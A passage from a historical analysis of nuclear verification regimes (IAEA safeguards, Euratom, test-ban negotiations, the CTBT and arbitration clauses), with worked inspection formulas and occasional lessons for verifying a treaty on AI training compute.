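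The Board's own penalties were about as strong as the help it could withdraw, so a state that had already learned to build reactors and mine uranium had little to lose. Willrich, a former lawyer at the US arms control agency, thought it unlikely that anyone would need these procedures in the foreseeable future, because a state would hardly accept safeguards unless it clearly intended to keep its promise. His reasoning was sound for a government that meant to stay peaceful, but governments and their intentions can change during the life of a reactor. The first formal findings against states came decades later.

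### Powers that stayed on paper

The Statute also keeps remnants of the 1940s plans. Under Article IX, the agency may store donated material in its own depots, and the Board decides how it is used. Article III lets the agency acquire its own plants if those available to it are inadequate. Article XII goes furthest in its terms for reprocessing, the chemical treatment that separates plutonium from used fuel. The agency may approve the method, and it may require a state to deposit any plutonium it doesn't need for research or for reactors that exist or are under construction. The agency must return the plutonium promptly when the state has a peaceful use for it.

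These provisions give the agency administrative authority. A power to hold surplus plutonium would have dealt with the most dangerous material directly, whereas inspectors can only report that a state has a large stock, and by the time they notice that some is missing, it may be in a bomb. Yet two decades after the Statute came into force, Stieff Research and Development described the reprocessing and deposit clause as "unused".

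One likely reason is that states did not much need the agency as a supplier. Willrich counted eight agreements for agency projects, with seven countries, by mid-1965. The United States alone had 39 civil cooperation agreements in effect at the end of 1964, and had distributed nuclear material worth about $117.5 million abroad. The agency handled so little fuel that it had few chances to demand surplus plutonium as a condition of supply.

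The agency had more success with inspection, because suppliers could hand it over without giving up their trade. In 1963 the IAEA Bulletin reported the first such transfer, in which the agency took over safeguards on nuclear cooperation between the United States and Japan. Several Board members called it a "break-through". Willrich counted 13 countries supplied by the United States and two supplied by Britain that had signed similar agreements by June 1965.

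The clause on reprocessing and deposits gave the agency the power to take custody of plutonium. The safeguards rules of 1965 cite it only to recommend that agreements keep newly produced plutonium under safeguards, which meant continuing to inspect it. In June 1965, an agreement between Denmark, Britain and the agency became the first to include such a provision.

### India's objection

India was the most persistent critic of the bargain. Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru had answered Eisenhower's proposal in a speech, published by the Permanent Mission of India to the UN, warning that a part of the world outside international control could "make all the mischief". The United Nations had kept some of the biggest countries out, so it could not control them.

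When the Board was about to vote on safeguards rules in March 1960, the Indian government explained its position in a memorandum, which the U.S. Embassy in New Delhi (1960) forwarded to Washington. The rules would bind only countries that sought the agency's help, which were the less industrialised ones, while countries that could build their own reactors would stay free of controls. States that had recently escaped colonial rule feared that foreign inspection of something as vital as power production would cost them their independence. India thought nothing would reassure them unless the great powers accepted the same system, whether or not they received aid.

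India also objected to safeguards on equipment and raw uranium. It argued that making a weapon takes a continuous supply of nuclear material and considerable skill as well as a reactor. A country with that skill could build its own reactors, so the controls would mainly affect countries that posed no threat. Uranium was an ordinary traded commodity, and some countries sold large amounts of it for military use. Strict conditions would only encourage buyers to develop their own mines. India was willing to accept safeguards on plutonium and enriched uranium until a universal system was possible.

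The Soviet Union and its allies also called the rules discriminatory, too onerous and too detailed. They doubted the rules' scientific basis and wanted the agency to work out safeguards separately for each project. The Board nevertheless approved the draft provisionally by 16 votes to none. India, Ceylon and the three Soviet-bloc members abstained, while Indonesia and the United Arab Republic took no part, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Background on IAEA Safeguards Document* (1960).

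Supporters of general rules had good reasons to oppose case-by-case safeguards. The working group that prepared the draft included both critics and supporters, and its British member complained that even this text left too many questions open. He expected these questions to overburden the Board and endanger project agreements, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Functions Under Articles III.A.5 and 6 and XII* (1960). General rules also let a state know, before it asked for help, what it would have to accept.

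They had no comparable answer to the charge of discrimination. American diplomats described the draft as a realistic balance of technical and political considerations. It may have been, but a compromise can still be unequal. No country was legally required to ask for aid, but that was little help to one that could not build a reactor by itself. In 1962 the United States placed four of its own reactors under agency safeguards, partly to give the inspectors somewhere to practise. However, it chose the reactors itself, and its weapons plants remained closed to the inspectors.

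India's technical argument was weaker. Its 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied without IAEA safeguards, so an imported reactor helped India make a bomb before India could easily have built a similar reactor itself. Stieff Research and Development noted that the IAEA was inspecting other Indian plants at the time.

### The first system, 1961

The Board gave its final approval on 31 January 1961. Specialists call the first system INFCIRC/26, after its document number. Under the IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards* (1961), the rules bound a state only once it had signed an agreement that contained them. They covered reactors that produced less than 100 megawatts of heat, the material in them, and small research facilities. The following kinds of help triggered safeguards:

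- Nuclear material from the agency, if all the peaceful nuclear material that counted towards the state's total exceeded a minimum. This was 10 tonnes for natural uranium, and 200 grams for plutonium or fully enriched uranium. The safeguards extended to plutonium made from the supplied material.
- A reactor or other major plant that the agency had supplied or substantially assisted.
- Specialised equipment and non-nuclear material that could substantially assist such a plant or otherwise serve a military purpose.

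Mines and ore-processing plants were exempt. Reactors below 3 megawatts were also exempt, provided that a state's exempt reactors did not exceed 6 megawatts in total. Without the 6-megawatt limit, a state could have avoided safeguards on its reactors by importing many small ones. A compute threshold that applies to each data centre separately has the same loophole.

The number of inspections depended on how accurately material could be measured. Nobody can measure the material in a reactor exactly, so an owner could hide a small theft within the error. The rules therefore required that the error between two inspections, defined as one standard deviation, stay within 0.2 kilograms of plutonium or fully enriched uranium. If a reactor used or could produce more than 1 kilogram and up to 5 kilograms a year, the agency could make one routine inspection annually. It could make two for up to 10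 kilograms, and so on up to six for 30. These steps correspond to a measurement error of about 4%, since 4% of 5 kilograms is 0.2 kilograms.

The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. A state that stole 0.2 kilograms between inspections would have needed 30 years to collect that much from a reactor inspected once a year, and five years from one inspected six times a year. But the new system was as vulnerable as the Soviet plan of 1947 to a large theft just after an inspection.

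The IAEA's *The Agency's Inspectorate* (1961) sets out the rules for inspection visits. The agency had to give at least a week's notice of a routine inspection, including the inspectors' names, arrival and departure times, and what they would inspect. It had to give at least 24 hours' notice of a special inspection, a non-routine visit to look into an incident. The state could choose the inspectors' points of entry and routes. Inspectors could test measuring instruments but not study their design, and they had to keep industrial secrets confidential.

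A state could also reject any inspector the agency proposed. The Director General then had to propose someone else, and could take the matter to the Board if repeated refusals threatened to impede inspections. In 1976 the Director General, Sigvard Eklund, publicly asked states to accept inspectors of any nationality, because country A might accept an inspector from country B while B refused one from A.

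The IAEA hired its first inspector two years after its founding and carried out its first inspection in 1962, as Davenport recounts. By mid-1965 the Board had authorised 14 officials to act as inspectors. That was far fewer than the American consultants of 1946 had thought necessary, but the IAEA was visiting mostly small reactors and did not try to watch every stage of production.

### One research reactor under the rules

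Suppose a country with no other nuclear material obtains a 2-megawatt research reactor through the agency, along with 4.5 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. The reactor is small enough to be exempt from safeguards, but the quantity of fuel is too large, so safeguards apply to the reactor for as long as it uses that fuel.

The agency converts the fuel into an equivalent amount of fully enriched uranium by multiplying its weight by the square of its enrichment:

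4.5 kg × 0.9² ≈ 3.6 kg

If the reactor neither uses nor produces more than this amount in a year, it falls in the range of 1 to 5 kilograms, and the agency may make one routine inspection a year.

Before the reactor starts, the owner's government submits the design for approval and agrees with the agency on what records to keep. It then normally sends two sets of reports a year. The operating report covers what the reactor has done since the last report and, as far as possible, what it will do next. The accounting report covers the fuel received, the fuel sent away and where the rest is. The government must notify the agency within 48 hours if an accident could damage or destroy fuel, or if more fuel is missing than normal losses explain. It must also report fuel transfers at least two weeks in advance.

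At the annual visit, inspectors compare the records with the reports, examine the reactor, measure or sample the fuel and test the instruments. They can return sooner for a special inspection if a report of an incident or transfer warrants one, or if unforeseen circumstances require immediate action, in which case the agency must explain the visit to the Board.

With 20 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20%, the country would have almost the same amount of uranium-235, but the equivalent would fall to 20 × 0.2² = 0.8 kilograms. For this amount, the 1961 rules required one routine report a year and no routine inspections. Squaring the enrichment gives much less weight to uranium that is harder to turn into a weapon. It also makes inspectors depend heavily on the stated enrichment, which they would not check in this case without a special inspection.

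### Large reactors and the revision of 1965

The 100-megawatt limit excluded most of the power stations that countries hoped to build. In February 1963 experts from eight countries, including India, the Soviet Union and the United States, met in Vienna to discuss larger reactors. A majority agreed to extend the safeguards to them, and the Board approved the extension in February 1964. The Soviet Union began to support IAEA safeguards in 1963, although it put none of its own civil plants under them.

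Under the IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards* (1964), the number of inspections continued to rise with the amount of material. Above 60 kilograms, where the calculation gave more than 12 inspections a year, inspectors had a right of access at all times. The Yankee power station in Massachusetts, which the United States placed under safeguards that year, could make more than 100 kilograms of plutonium annually. The American agreement covered four reactors. At two of them, it allowed the IAEA to station inspectors in the country for continuous inspection, or to visit without advance notice.

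The revised system of 1965, known as INFCIRC/66, addressed the old Soviet fear that continuous inspection would turn into management. The IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards System (1965, as Provisionally Extended in 1966 and 1968)* (1968) forbids inspectors to operate a plant or direct its staff to carry out any operation, even if they are there every day. The agency may ask a state to stop building or running a plant only if the Board explicitly decides to. Safeguards must also avoid hampering a state's economic development, and the agency must protect commercial secrets.

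The revision also weakened the agency's say over design. In 1961 the agency had to approve a plant's design, partly by judging whether the plant would further a military purpose, which the working group of 1960 had already warned was difficult to determine. From 1965 the agency "reviewed" the design solely to make sure that safeguards would work there, which is close to pure verification. A state might still lose the agency's help if the agency objected, because the design of an agency project had to be reviewed before the project was approved.

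Specialised equipment no longer triggered safeguards on its own, which removed one of India's complaints. A state could also ask to exempt up to a kilogram of plutonium or enriched uranium. But the agency extended safeguards to plants where material is easier to steal because it is not locked inside a working reactor.

| Year | What the system newly covered | Most routine inspections allowed |
|---|---|---|
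| 1961 | Reactors below 100 megawatts of heat | Six a year |
| 1964 | Reactors of 100 megawatts and above | Twelve a year, or access at all times above 60 kg |
| 1966 | Reprocessing plants | Two a year, or access at all times above 5 kg |
| 1968 | Conversion and fabrication plants, which prepare material and make fuel | Two a year, or access at all times above 5 kg |

The kilograms in the table are "effective kilograms", which count plutonium at full weight and uranium at a lower weight the less enriched it is. For reprocessing plants that handled more than 60 effective kilograms a year, the agency expected that access at all times would mean continuous inspection. The extensions did not include special procedures for uranium enrichment plants.

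Safeguards still applied only to the items specified in each agreement. The 1968 NPT changed this for states that joined without nuclear weapons, and a 1971 model agreement set out their wider duties. States outside the treaty could keep the older type of agreement, and three still had such agreements at the end of 2006, according to an IAEA statement that the Acronym Institute reproduced.

### Euratom

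Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany chose a much stronger form of control in March 1957, when they signed the treaty that created Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. The treaty gave Euratom's inspectors a right of access in almost the same words as Article XII of the IAEA Statute, but it also made Euratom a supranational body with authority over companies in its member states as well as over the governments.

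Under the Euratom Treaty, safeguards apply to civil nuclear material throughout the Community, even where no aid was given. If someone refuses an inspection, the Commission, Euratom's executive, asks the president of the Community's Court of Justice for an order, and the president must decide within three days. In urgent cases the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the president's approval afterwards. The national authorities must then make sure the inspectors get in. The IAEA could only report a refusal to its Board.

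When a company breaks the rules, the Commission can warn it, withdraw financial or technical help, take away its nuclear material or, in agreement with the state concerned, put it under outside management for up to four months. The Commission also approves reprocessing methods and can require deposits of surplus material. Plutonium and enriched uranium under safeguards formally belong to the Community, but their holders may use them freely within the rules. If a company challenges a penalty, the Court makes the final decision rather than governments.

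These powers enforced a weaker rule than the IAEA's. Euratom inspectors check that users do not divert material from its declared use, and the treaty exempts material being processed for defence or already in military hands. France could therefore build nuclear weapons without breaking the treaty, whereas a state that received help through the IAEA could not use that help for any military purpose. Euratom's strong inspection powers were probably easier to accept because they did not restrict the French weapons programme.

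Euratom also had only six members, who were building a common market and shared a court. Rivals outside such an arrangement have less reason to trust it. During the NPT negotiations, some European states proposed to inspect themselves because they feared that international safeguards would be used for industrial espionage. The United States opposed the idea, according to Davenport.

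## 1958 to 1996: test-ban bodies that collect data and leave judgment to states

A ban on nuclear tests looks easier to verify than a promise to use reactors peacefully, because every test breaks the ban and instruments in other countries can record the waves from the explosion. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tried to negotiate a complete ban from 1958 to 1963 but failed, mainly because a small underground test could be mistaken for an earthquake.

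### Earthquakes and explosions

On 19 September 1957 the United States exploded a device called Rainier under the Nevada desert. The blast had the force of 1,700 tons of TNT, and the rock trapped all the radioactive debris. Aircraft can collect debris from a test in the open air, but distant observers can detect a contained underground test only by its seismic waves.

In 1958 seismologists accepted only one way to tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, so the first wave to arrive should lift the ground at every distant station. In an earthquake the rock slips, and the ground should drop first at some stations. But if the signal is weak, background noise hides this first movement. Some ten earthquakes a day around the world produced signals about as strong as Rainier's, according to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for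 Monitoring a CTBT*.

### The Geneva experts' system

Scientists from both blocs met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958 to design a control system. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts and thought existing earthquake stations could cover underground tests. Western experts objected that a host country's staff could make an explosion look like an earthquake by swapping a few wires. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 stations to identify 90% of events of one kiloton or more, which the Soviet delegation would not accept.

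William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismographs, and ten ships. He expected it to identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the rest, which the Soviets put at 20 a year and the Americans at 100. Each team might have to search 40 to 80 square miles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*

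The experts recommended a system along these lines, and Eisenhower proposed starting treaty negotiations that October. The National Security Archive points out that the experts' report was vague about who would staff the posts and how the international organisation would decide on an inspection. The West wanted every suspicious unidentified event to lead to an inspection, while the Soviet Union wanted a control commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member.

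The Americans soon lost confidence in the technical half of the agreement as well. In January 1959 they told the Soviets that new tests in Nevada showed the system's threshold was nearer 20 kilotons than five. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China might be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. He had little data, because only two of the eight new underground explosions had produced usable measurements. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the true number of such earthquakes was about zero.

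Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, then calculated that a bomb in a large enough cavity would produce a signal up to 300 times weaker. Soviet scientists accepted the theory but saw no proof that it would work in practice. They also asked why a country that wanted a ban was spending money on ways to evade it. The question was fair, but a verification system is hard to trust until someone has tried to cheat it. The Americans themselves found the method difficult. By 1965 they had spent more than $3.2 million on a trial without starting to dig the cavity.

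### Who would order an inspection?

In February 1959 the Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, said that his government would have no confidence in international staff even at posts in India, Sweden or Mexico, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Deadlock at Geneva*. The negotiators had planned for a single neutral administrator to run the control system, but in March 1961 the Soviet Union demanded a board of three, with one member from each bloc and one neutral, who would all have to agree.

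Unanimity would have given the Soviet member a veto over the inspectors' daily work. That veto would have gone further than the one Baruch attacked in 1946, which protected a state only from punishment.

Still, a single administrator would have had real power over the states inspected. Clear technical criteria for inspections would have left the administrator little to decide, but the two sides could not agree on any. The Soviets wanted inspections only where an event showed positive signs of an explosion. The Americans and British replied that no such signs were known, and wanted to inspect any event they could not identify as an earthquake. The Soviet rule would have allowed almost no inspections, while under the Western rule the Soviet Union could have been inspected after ordinary earthquakes.

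In March 1962 the talks moved to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, where eight non-aligned countries joined the two blocs. On 16 April the eight submitted a joint memorandum. A speaker recalled in the committee's records that they had described it as a set of new ideas and not a complete blueprint. The memorandum proposed that national stations send their data to an international commission of scientists. If the commission found an event suspicious, the state concerned would have to help explain it and could invite the scientists to visit. Each government would decide for itself how to respond to the commission's report.

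Both sides accepted the memorandum as a basis for talks, but they read it differently. The Soviet Union took it to mean that the commission could visit only if the host invited it. A British delegate insisted in the ENDC that inspection be mandatory. The American delegation called "invitational inspection" a misreading, according to the US State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee*.

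Inspection by invitation lets an innocent state clear itself, and a refusal gives other states a reason to suspect a test. But a state that regards all foreign inspectors as spies will refuse whether or not it is guilty, so the West would have learned little from a Soviet refusal.

The West also declined to let neutral countries decide which events to inspect. Its draft treaty of August 1962 provided for a scientific commission of four Western, four Eastern and seven non-aligned members. The eight non-aligned countries suggested that this commission, rather than the rival nuclear power, choose the events. The Western governments would let the commission set technical standards, but they refused to let inspections on Soviet territory depend on the votes of its seven non-aligned members.

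### Three inspections or seven

From 1960 the negotiators tried to avoid arguing over each event by agreeing on a number of inspections a year.

| Date | American position on inspections in the Soviet Union | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1960 | About 20, or 30% of unidentified events | No quota |
| March 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| Spring 1962 | Inspections mainly in a part of Siberia with few earthquakes | None |
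| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 3 |
| Early 1963 | 7 | 3 |

Better data helped bring the American number down. Seismologists had estimated that the Soviet Union had 100 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75, then thought equivalent to an explosion of about 20 kilotons, but newer records lowered the estimate to about 40 earthquakes. By August 1962 the Americans expected only 10 to 15 events of that size a year to remain unidentified.

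Suppose 12 events remain unexplained and one is a secret test. If inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test site, seven visits have a 58% chance of finding it and three have a 25% chance. If two of the 12 are tests, the chance of finding at least one rises to 85% with seven visits and 45% with three. Seismologists could estimate how many events would remain unexplained, but not whether a 45% risk of exposure would deter the Soviet government, or how much undetected testing the United States could tolerate. An article in War on the Rocks describes both numbers of visits, seven and three, as political judgments about acceptable uncertainty.

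The quota also left out how accurately a suspicious event could be located and identified, which mattered as much as the number of visits. When the United States exploded a three-kiloton device in New Mexico in December 1961, the estimated location was so far off that the real site lay outside the 200 square kilometres the Soviet Union had offered to open around a suspicious event. The estimated depth was 130 kilometres, which would have marked the test as an earthquake, but the actual depth was about 350 metres.

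On 2 July 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed on this treaty in Moscow by 25 July. It had no international control body, because each state could watch for these tests from outside the others' territory. Over the next three decades, the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. Richards and Zavales conclude, however, that by the late 1960s seismologists could already monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963.

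### Enough to detect cheating, too much for safety

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) offers a general explanation for failures like this one. Inspections must reveal enough to expose cheating, but they may also uncover weaknesses that the inspecting state could exploit in a war or an arms race. A deal therefore needs a level of inspection that satisfies one side without exposing too much about the other, and such a level may not exist.

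In their model, two states bargain every year over something worth 1 a year in total. The host can arm in secret, and the other state can inspect it. The main quantities are:

- *t*, the chance that inspection exposes a year of secret arming;
- δ, the weight that both states give next year compared with this year, so that the whole stake is worth 1/(1 − δ);
- λ, the chance that a year of secret arming succeeds, and *k*, its cost;
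- *I(t)* and *H(t)*, what the inspecting state and the host can expect from open conflict when inspections have reached level *t*;
- *N*, what the host can expect from conflict once it has new arms, and *V*, what it can expect if there is no deal.

Conflict here can mean an arms race as well as a war. When conflict is the inspecting state's best response to cheating, a deal with inspections is possible only if both of these conditions hold:

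Transparency: δ[λ + *t*(1 − λ)] × [1/(1 − δ) − *I(t)* − *H(t)*] ≥ δλ[*N* − *H(t)*] − *k*

Security: 1 + δ*I(t)* − *k* + δ[λ*N* + (1 − λ)*V*] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The left side of the transparency condition is the chance that cheating is detected, multiplied by the most the host can lose, which is what the deal saves the two states. The right side is what the host gains by cheating. The security condition compares the whole stake with what the two states could get by leaving the deal. The inspecting state could use what it has learned to attack, and the host could expel the inspectors and arm. If these options are together worth more than the stake, no division of it will keep both states in the deal.

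To see how both conditions can fail, take δ = 0.9, so that the stake is worth 10. Secret arming costs 0.1 a year and succeeds with a chance of 10%, *N* is 8 and *V* is 4. Without inspections, conflict would give the inspecting state 5.5 and the host 4, and destroy the remaining 0.5. Now let inspections shift the military balance, so that *I(t)* = 5.5 + *t* and *H(t)* = 4 − *t*. The conditions become:

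Transparency: 0.045 + 0.405*t* ≥ 0.26 + 0.09*t*, so *t* must be at least 0.68

Security: 9.81 + 0.9*t* ≤ 10, so *t* can be at most 0.21

The host will cheat unless inspectors have at least a 68% chance of catching it, but once that chance exceeds 21%, the other state does better by exploiting what its inspectors find. A 50% chance is worse, because the host will cheat and the other state will still gain by exploiting the findings. If the same inspections leaked only a fifth as much useful information, a deal would be possible at any chance of detection from 56% up, even though the host would want to arm just as much. This is why designers of verification, including verification of AI compute, try so hard to limit what inspectors learn by accident.

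The Soviet side of the test-ban talks fits the model well. According to a secret American paper from 1963, quoted by Coe and Vaynman, Moscow's main worry was that access to its territory "might yield additional target information" for an attack on its forces. A lesser worry was having an authority on Soviet soil that the government did not control.

The model is less convincing about the last stage of the talks. Once the Soviet Union had offered three visits, four more would probably not have exposed much more of its territory, especially if it could steer inspectors away from secret sites. President Kennedy also needed two-thirds of the Senate, and in early 1963 a complete ban did not seem to have enough support even if the two sides agreed on a number of visits. Coe and Vaynman reply that, without the trade-off, both governments could have accepted as much inspection as the most sceptical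 faction wanted. That would have satisfied people who feared Soviet cheating, but not those who wanted to keep testing. The American military chiefs made a large underground test programme a condition for supporting even the partial ban.

In principle, an international inspectorate avoids the trade-off by telling the other side only whether the host has complied. Coe and Vaynman add that both states must trust it to report cheating and to keep everything else secret. The Soviet Union did not trust a neutral administrator or neutral staff to do this, and the West would not let a partly neutral commission choose the sites.

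### The treaty of 1996

Negotiators returned to a complete test ban in the 1990s at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus. They failed to reach consensus in August 1996, so the UN General Assembly adopted the text by vote on 10 September, according to *30 years later* (2026), an article from IPPNW, a doctors' movement against nuclear weapons.

The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996; text from the Centre for International Law) bans all nuclear explosions and provides for an organisation in Vienna with three organs: a conference of all member states, an Executive Council of 51 of them, and a Technical Secretariat. The Secretariat supervises a worldwide network of sensors that detect waves in the ground, the oceans and the air, as well as radioactive particles in the air. The host states own and operate the stations, but all the data goes to an International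 Data Centre within the Secretariat.

The centre processes the measurements and gives every member equal access to the raw data and the analysis, so states with few instruments or experts of their own don't have to take an American or Russian accusation on trust. States with better equipment can still use their own intelligence. The Secretariat does not rule on whether an event was a banned test, whereas IAEA inspectors report non-compliance themselves.

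A member that suspects a test can request an on-site inspection. If at least 30 of the Council's 51 members vote in favour, the accused state must admit the inspectors, though it may protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. No state has a veto, but any 22 members can block an inspection by voting against it or abstaining. The seats are divided among six regions, and the three largest groups hold 29 between them, so an accuser needs votes from at least four regions.

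This arrangement settles the old quarrel by letting a large group of governments decide, instead of putting a neutral official or the rival powers in charge. The Council can ask a state to correct the problem or refer the case to the full conference. The treaty does not make arbitration compulsory, and two members can take a dispute to the International Court of Justice only if both agree.

### Sensors without a treaty in force

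The treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine had not as of September 2026. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified it; India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The treaty had 179 parties by then, but they cannot get the Council or the inspections until those nine states ratify.

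The sensors still work, and a preparatory organisation runs the network. Its head, Robert Floyd, spoke of 307 stations in an interview with Altun and Oran (2026), *Türkiye, nükleer deneme karşıtı anlaşmanın güçlü destekçilerinden biri*. Richards and Zavales put the main seismic network's detection threshold at about magnitude 3.25 in Eurasia and North America. If their formulas hold for such small explosions, that is roughly 150 tons of TNT in Nevada and 25 tons at the former Soviet site in Kazakhstan, far below the five kilotons of 1958. A larger test could still escape detection if it took place in a cavity.

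*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) counts the network among the nuclear verification systems with no known major failure. States have carried out fewer than a dozen tests since 1996, six of them by North Korea, compared with more than 2,000 before. The sensors probably explain only part of this decline, since the major powers had other reasons to stop testing. The record is also weak evidence about monitoring AI, because training runs do not produce seismic waves that other countries can detect.

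In late 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of secret testing and said he had ordered American tests "on an equal basis". Both countries deny the accusation, and Russia says it will resume testing only if the United States does so first, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). If the treaty were in force, a member could ask the Council to send inspectors to the suspected site. For now, governments can compare sensor data but have no right under the treaty to an inspection.

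## 1968 to 1997: wider access, host protections and arbitration clauses

The NPT of 1968 required every member without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, including material it had mined or made itself. The treaty did not specify how inspections would work, so a committee open to all IAEA members negotiated a model agreement between June 1970 and March 1971. The Board approved this model, INFCIRC/153, in April 1971, and it is the basis of the agreements that these states sign.

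West Germany and Italy had objected to IAEA inspectors, some of whom might be Soviet citizens, in plants that Euratom already inspected. Bunn, an American negotiator of the treaty, describes the compromise in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* (2006). Euratom's inspectors would act like a company's bookkeepers, and the IAEA's like outside accountants who check the books. Neither the American nor the Soviet delegation had permission to change its position, so the Americans reported the compromise to Washington as a Soviet draft and the Soviets reported it to Moscow as an American one. The Euratom countries that signed the treaty then put off ratifying it until they were satisfied with the inspection rules, which gave them strong influence over the writing of INFCIRC/153.

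### What the inspectors try to detect

The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the published text of the model, sets the aim as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" to weapons "or for purposes unknown". The risk of early detection is meant to deter diversion. Because of the words "purposes unknown", inspectors who find plutonium missing do not have to show that it went into a bomb.

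The model leaves "timely" and "significant" undefined. The IAEA later settled on 8 kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity, and on about a month for detecting the loss of material that could go almost directly into a weapon. Its main method is accounting:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 800 and ships 780. It should have 120 kilograms left, but inspectors measure 112, so 8 kilograms are unaccounted for. If the combined measurement error has a standard deviation of 8 kilograms, a plant that had diverted nothing would show a shortfall at least this large about one year in six. Under the model, the agency therefore states the missing amount together with the limits of accuracy, but someone still has to decide what the figure means.

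### Protections for the host

The state keeps accounts of all its nuclear material, and the IAEA checks them with its own measurements. The agency must make full use of the state's system and avoid duplicating it. On routine visits, inspectors may see only the records and "strategic points" agreed in advance, where they can measure or watch the flow of material.

A state can reject any inspector the agency proposes, as it could under the 1961 rules. The state has 30 days to answer, and it can have an accepted inspector withdrawn at any time.

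The ceilings on routine inspection are new. Each reactor adds 50 inspector-days a year to the state's maximum. For a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the formula is

maximum inspector-days a year = 30 × √E

where *E* is the plant's stock or yearly throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is larger. The maximum for such a plant is never set below 450 days. A plant with 900 effective kilograms gets 900 inspector-days, or three inspectors for 300 days each, and a plant four times as large gets only twice as many. The 1965 rules had given inspectors access at all times to plants with this much material. The model's ceilings are totals for the whole country, however, so the agency can spend more of its days at one reactor and fewer at another. A state that thinks one plant is getting too much attention can ask for consultations.

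To protect secrets, the agency may require only the minimum information it needs. It can study especially sensitive designs on the state's premises, without taking copies to Vienna. It may share what it learns with other states only as far as its Board needs to know. A state may withdraw material from safeguards for a military use that the NPT allows, such as fuel for a submarine. The agency must agree to the timing and the reporting, but has no right to approve the military activity or learn its secrets.

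These protections hinder inspectors little when the material is where the state says it is, but they become a serious obstacle when the state has hidden something.

### Which disputes can go to arbitration

Five paragraphs of the model deal with disagreements:

- Either side can ask for consultations about what the agreement means or how to apply it (paragraph 20).
- The state can have the Board consider such a question, and take part in the discussion (21).
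- If negotiation fails, either side can take the dispute to an arbitral tribunal, whose decision binds both (22).
- The Board can demand that the state act without delay if this is essential and urgent for verification, even while a dispute is going through these procedures (18).
- The Board can find that the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion", and report this to the Security Council (19). Neither this finding nor any action the Board takes because of it can go to arbitration.

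The state and the agency each appoint one member of the tribunal, and those two elect a third as chairman. If one side has not appointed its arbitrator within 30 days, either side can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to make the appointment. The same applies if the two arbitrators cannot agree on a chairman within another 30 days. A state therefore cannot prevent a case by refusing to take part. The tribunal sets its own procedure, and any decision needs two votes.

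The IAEA can ask for a special inspection of a building outside the agreed strategic points if it considers the state's information inadequate, but access requires the state's agreement. If the state refuses, either side can ask arbitrators whether the inspection is necessary. The Board can order the state to open the building without waiting for the arbitrators to decide. If the state still refuses, the Board can conclude that the agency cannot verify non-diversion, and arbitrators may not review that conclusion.

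Under the exclusion, an accused state cannot ask independent arbitrators to overturn the finding, nor can the IAEA ask them to confirm a finding that the state calls political. The Board, now made up of 35 governments, alone decides the most serious question. It must consider how much assurance the inspections have given and allow the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it, but the state cannot appeal.

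*Safeguards Non-Compliance and the Utility of Arbitration under Safeguards Agreements* (Fisher and Mayhew, 2023) reports that the negotiators debated whether arbitration should cover disputes about diversion. They adopted the IAEA Secretariat's proposal to exclude these disputes so that arbitrators would not detract from the Board's powers. The negotiators also removed a reference to compliance from the draft of paragraph 19. The word "non-compliance" does not appear in the model agreement, which leaves the Director General and the Board some discretion over what counts as a deliberate breach.

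Governments probably kept the finding out of arbitration because they wanted to decide for themselves how much doubt they would tolerate. Speed is a good reason to keep arbitrators out of an urgent case, since appointing a tribunal could take two months and a state might build a bomb in less. It is a less likely explanation for ruling out later review, because paragraph 18 already lets the Board act during arbitration. The drafters could have let a tribunal review the finding afterwards without delaying anyone.

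When Fisher and Mayhew wrote, neither the IAEA nor any state had ever used the arbitration clause. The Board had reported six states to the Security Council, but all six cases fell under the exclusion. Fisher and Mayhew suggest that arbitration might suit a lesser dispute, such as a state's prolonged obstruction of inspectors. They also see why both sides avoid it, because the agency would lose credibility if it lost, and a state that won might encourage others to bring weak cases. Quiet diplomacy has usually been enough to resolve disputes.

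An interviewee in Iran Daily's *Iran’s Nuclear Dossier Still Plagued by Politicization* (2025) mentioned arbitration as a possible way to settle whether the ordinary rules apply to nuclear sites damaged in a war. The arbitration clause was written for questions of interpretation like this one. Whether two rounds of AI training count as one run is also a question of interpretation. If a compute treaty copied the clause, arbitrators could answer that question, but they could not review a finding by the treaty's governing board that it was unable to verify compliance.

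### The route to the International Court of Justice

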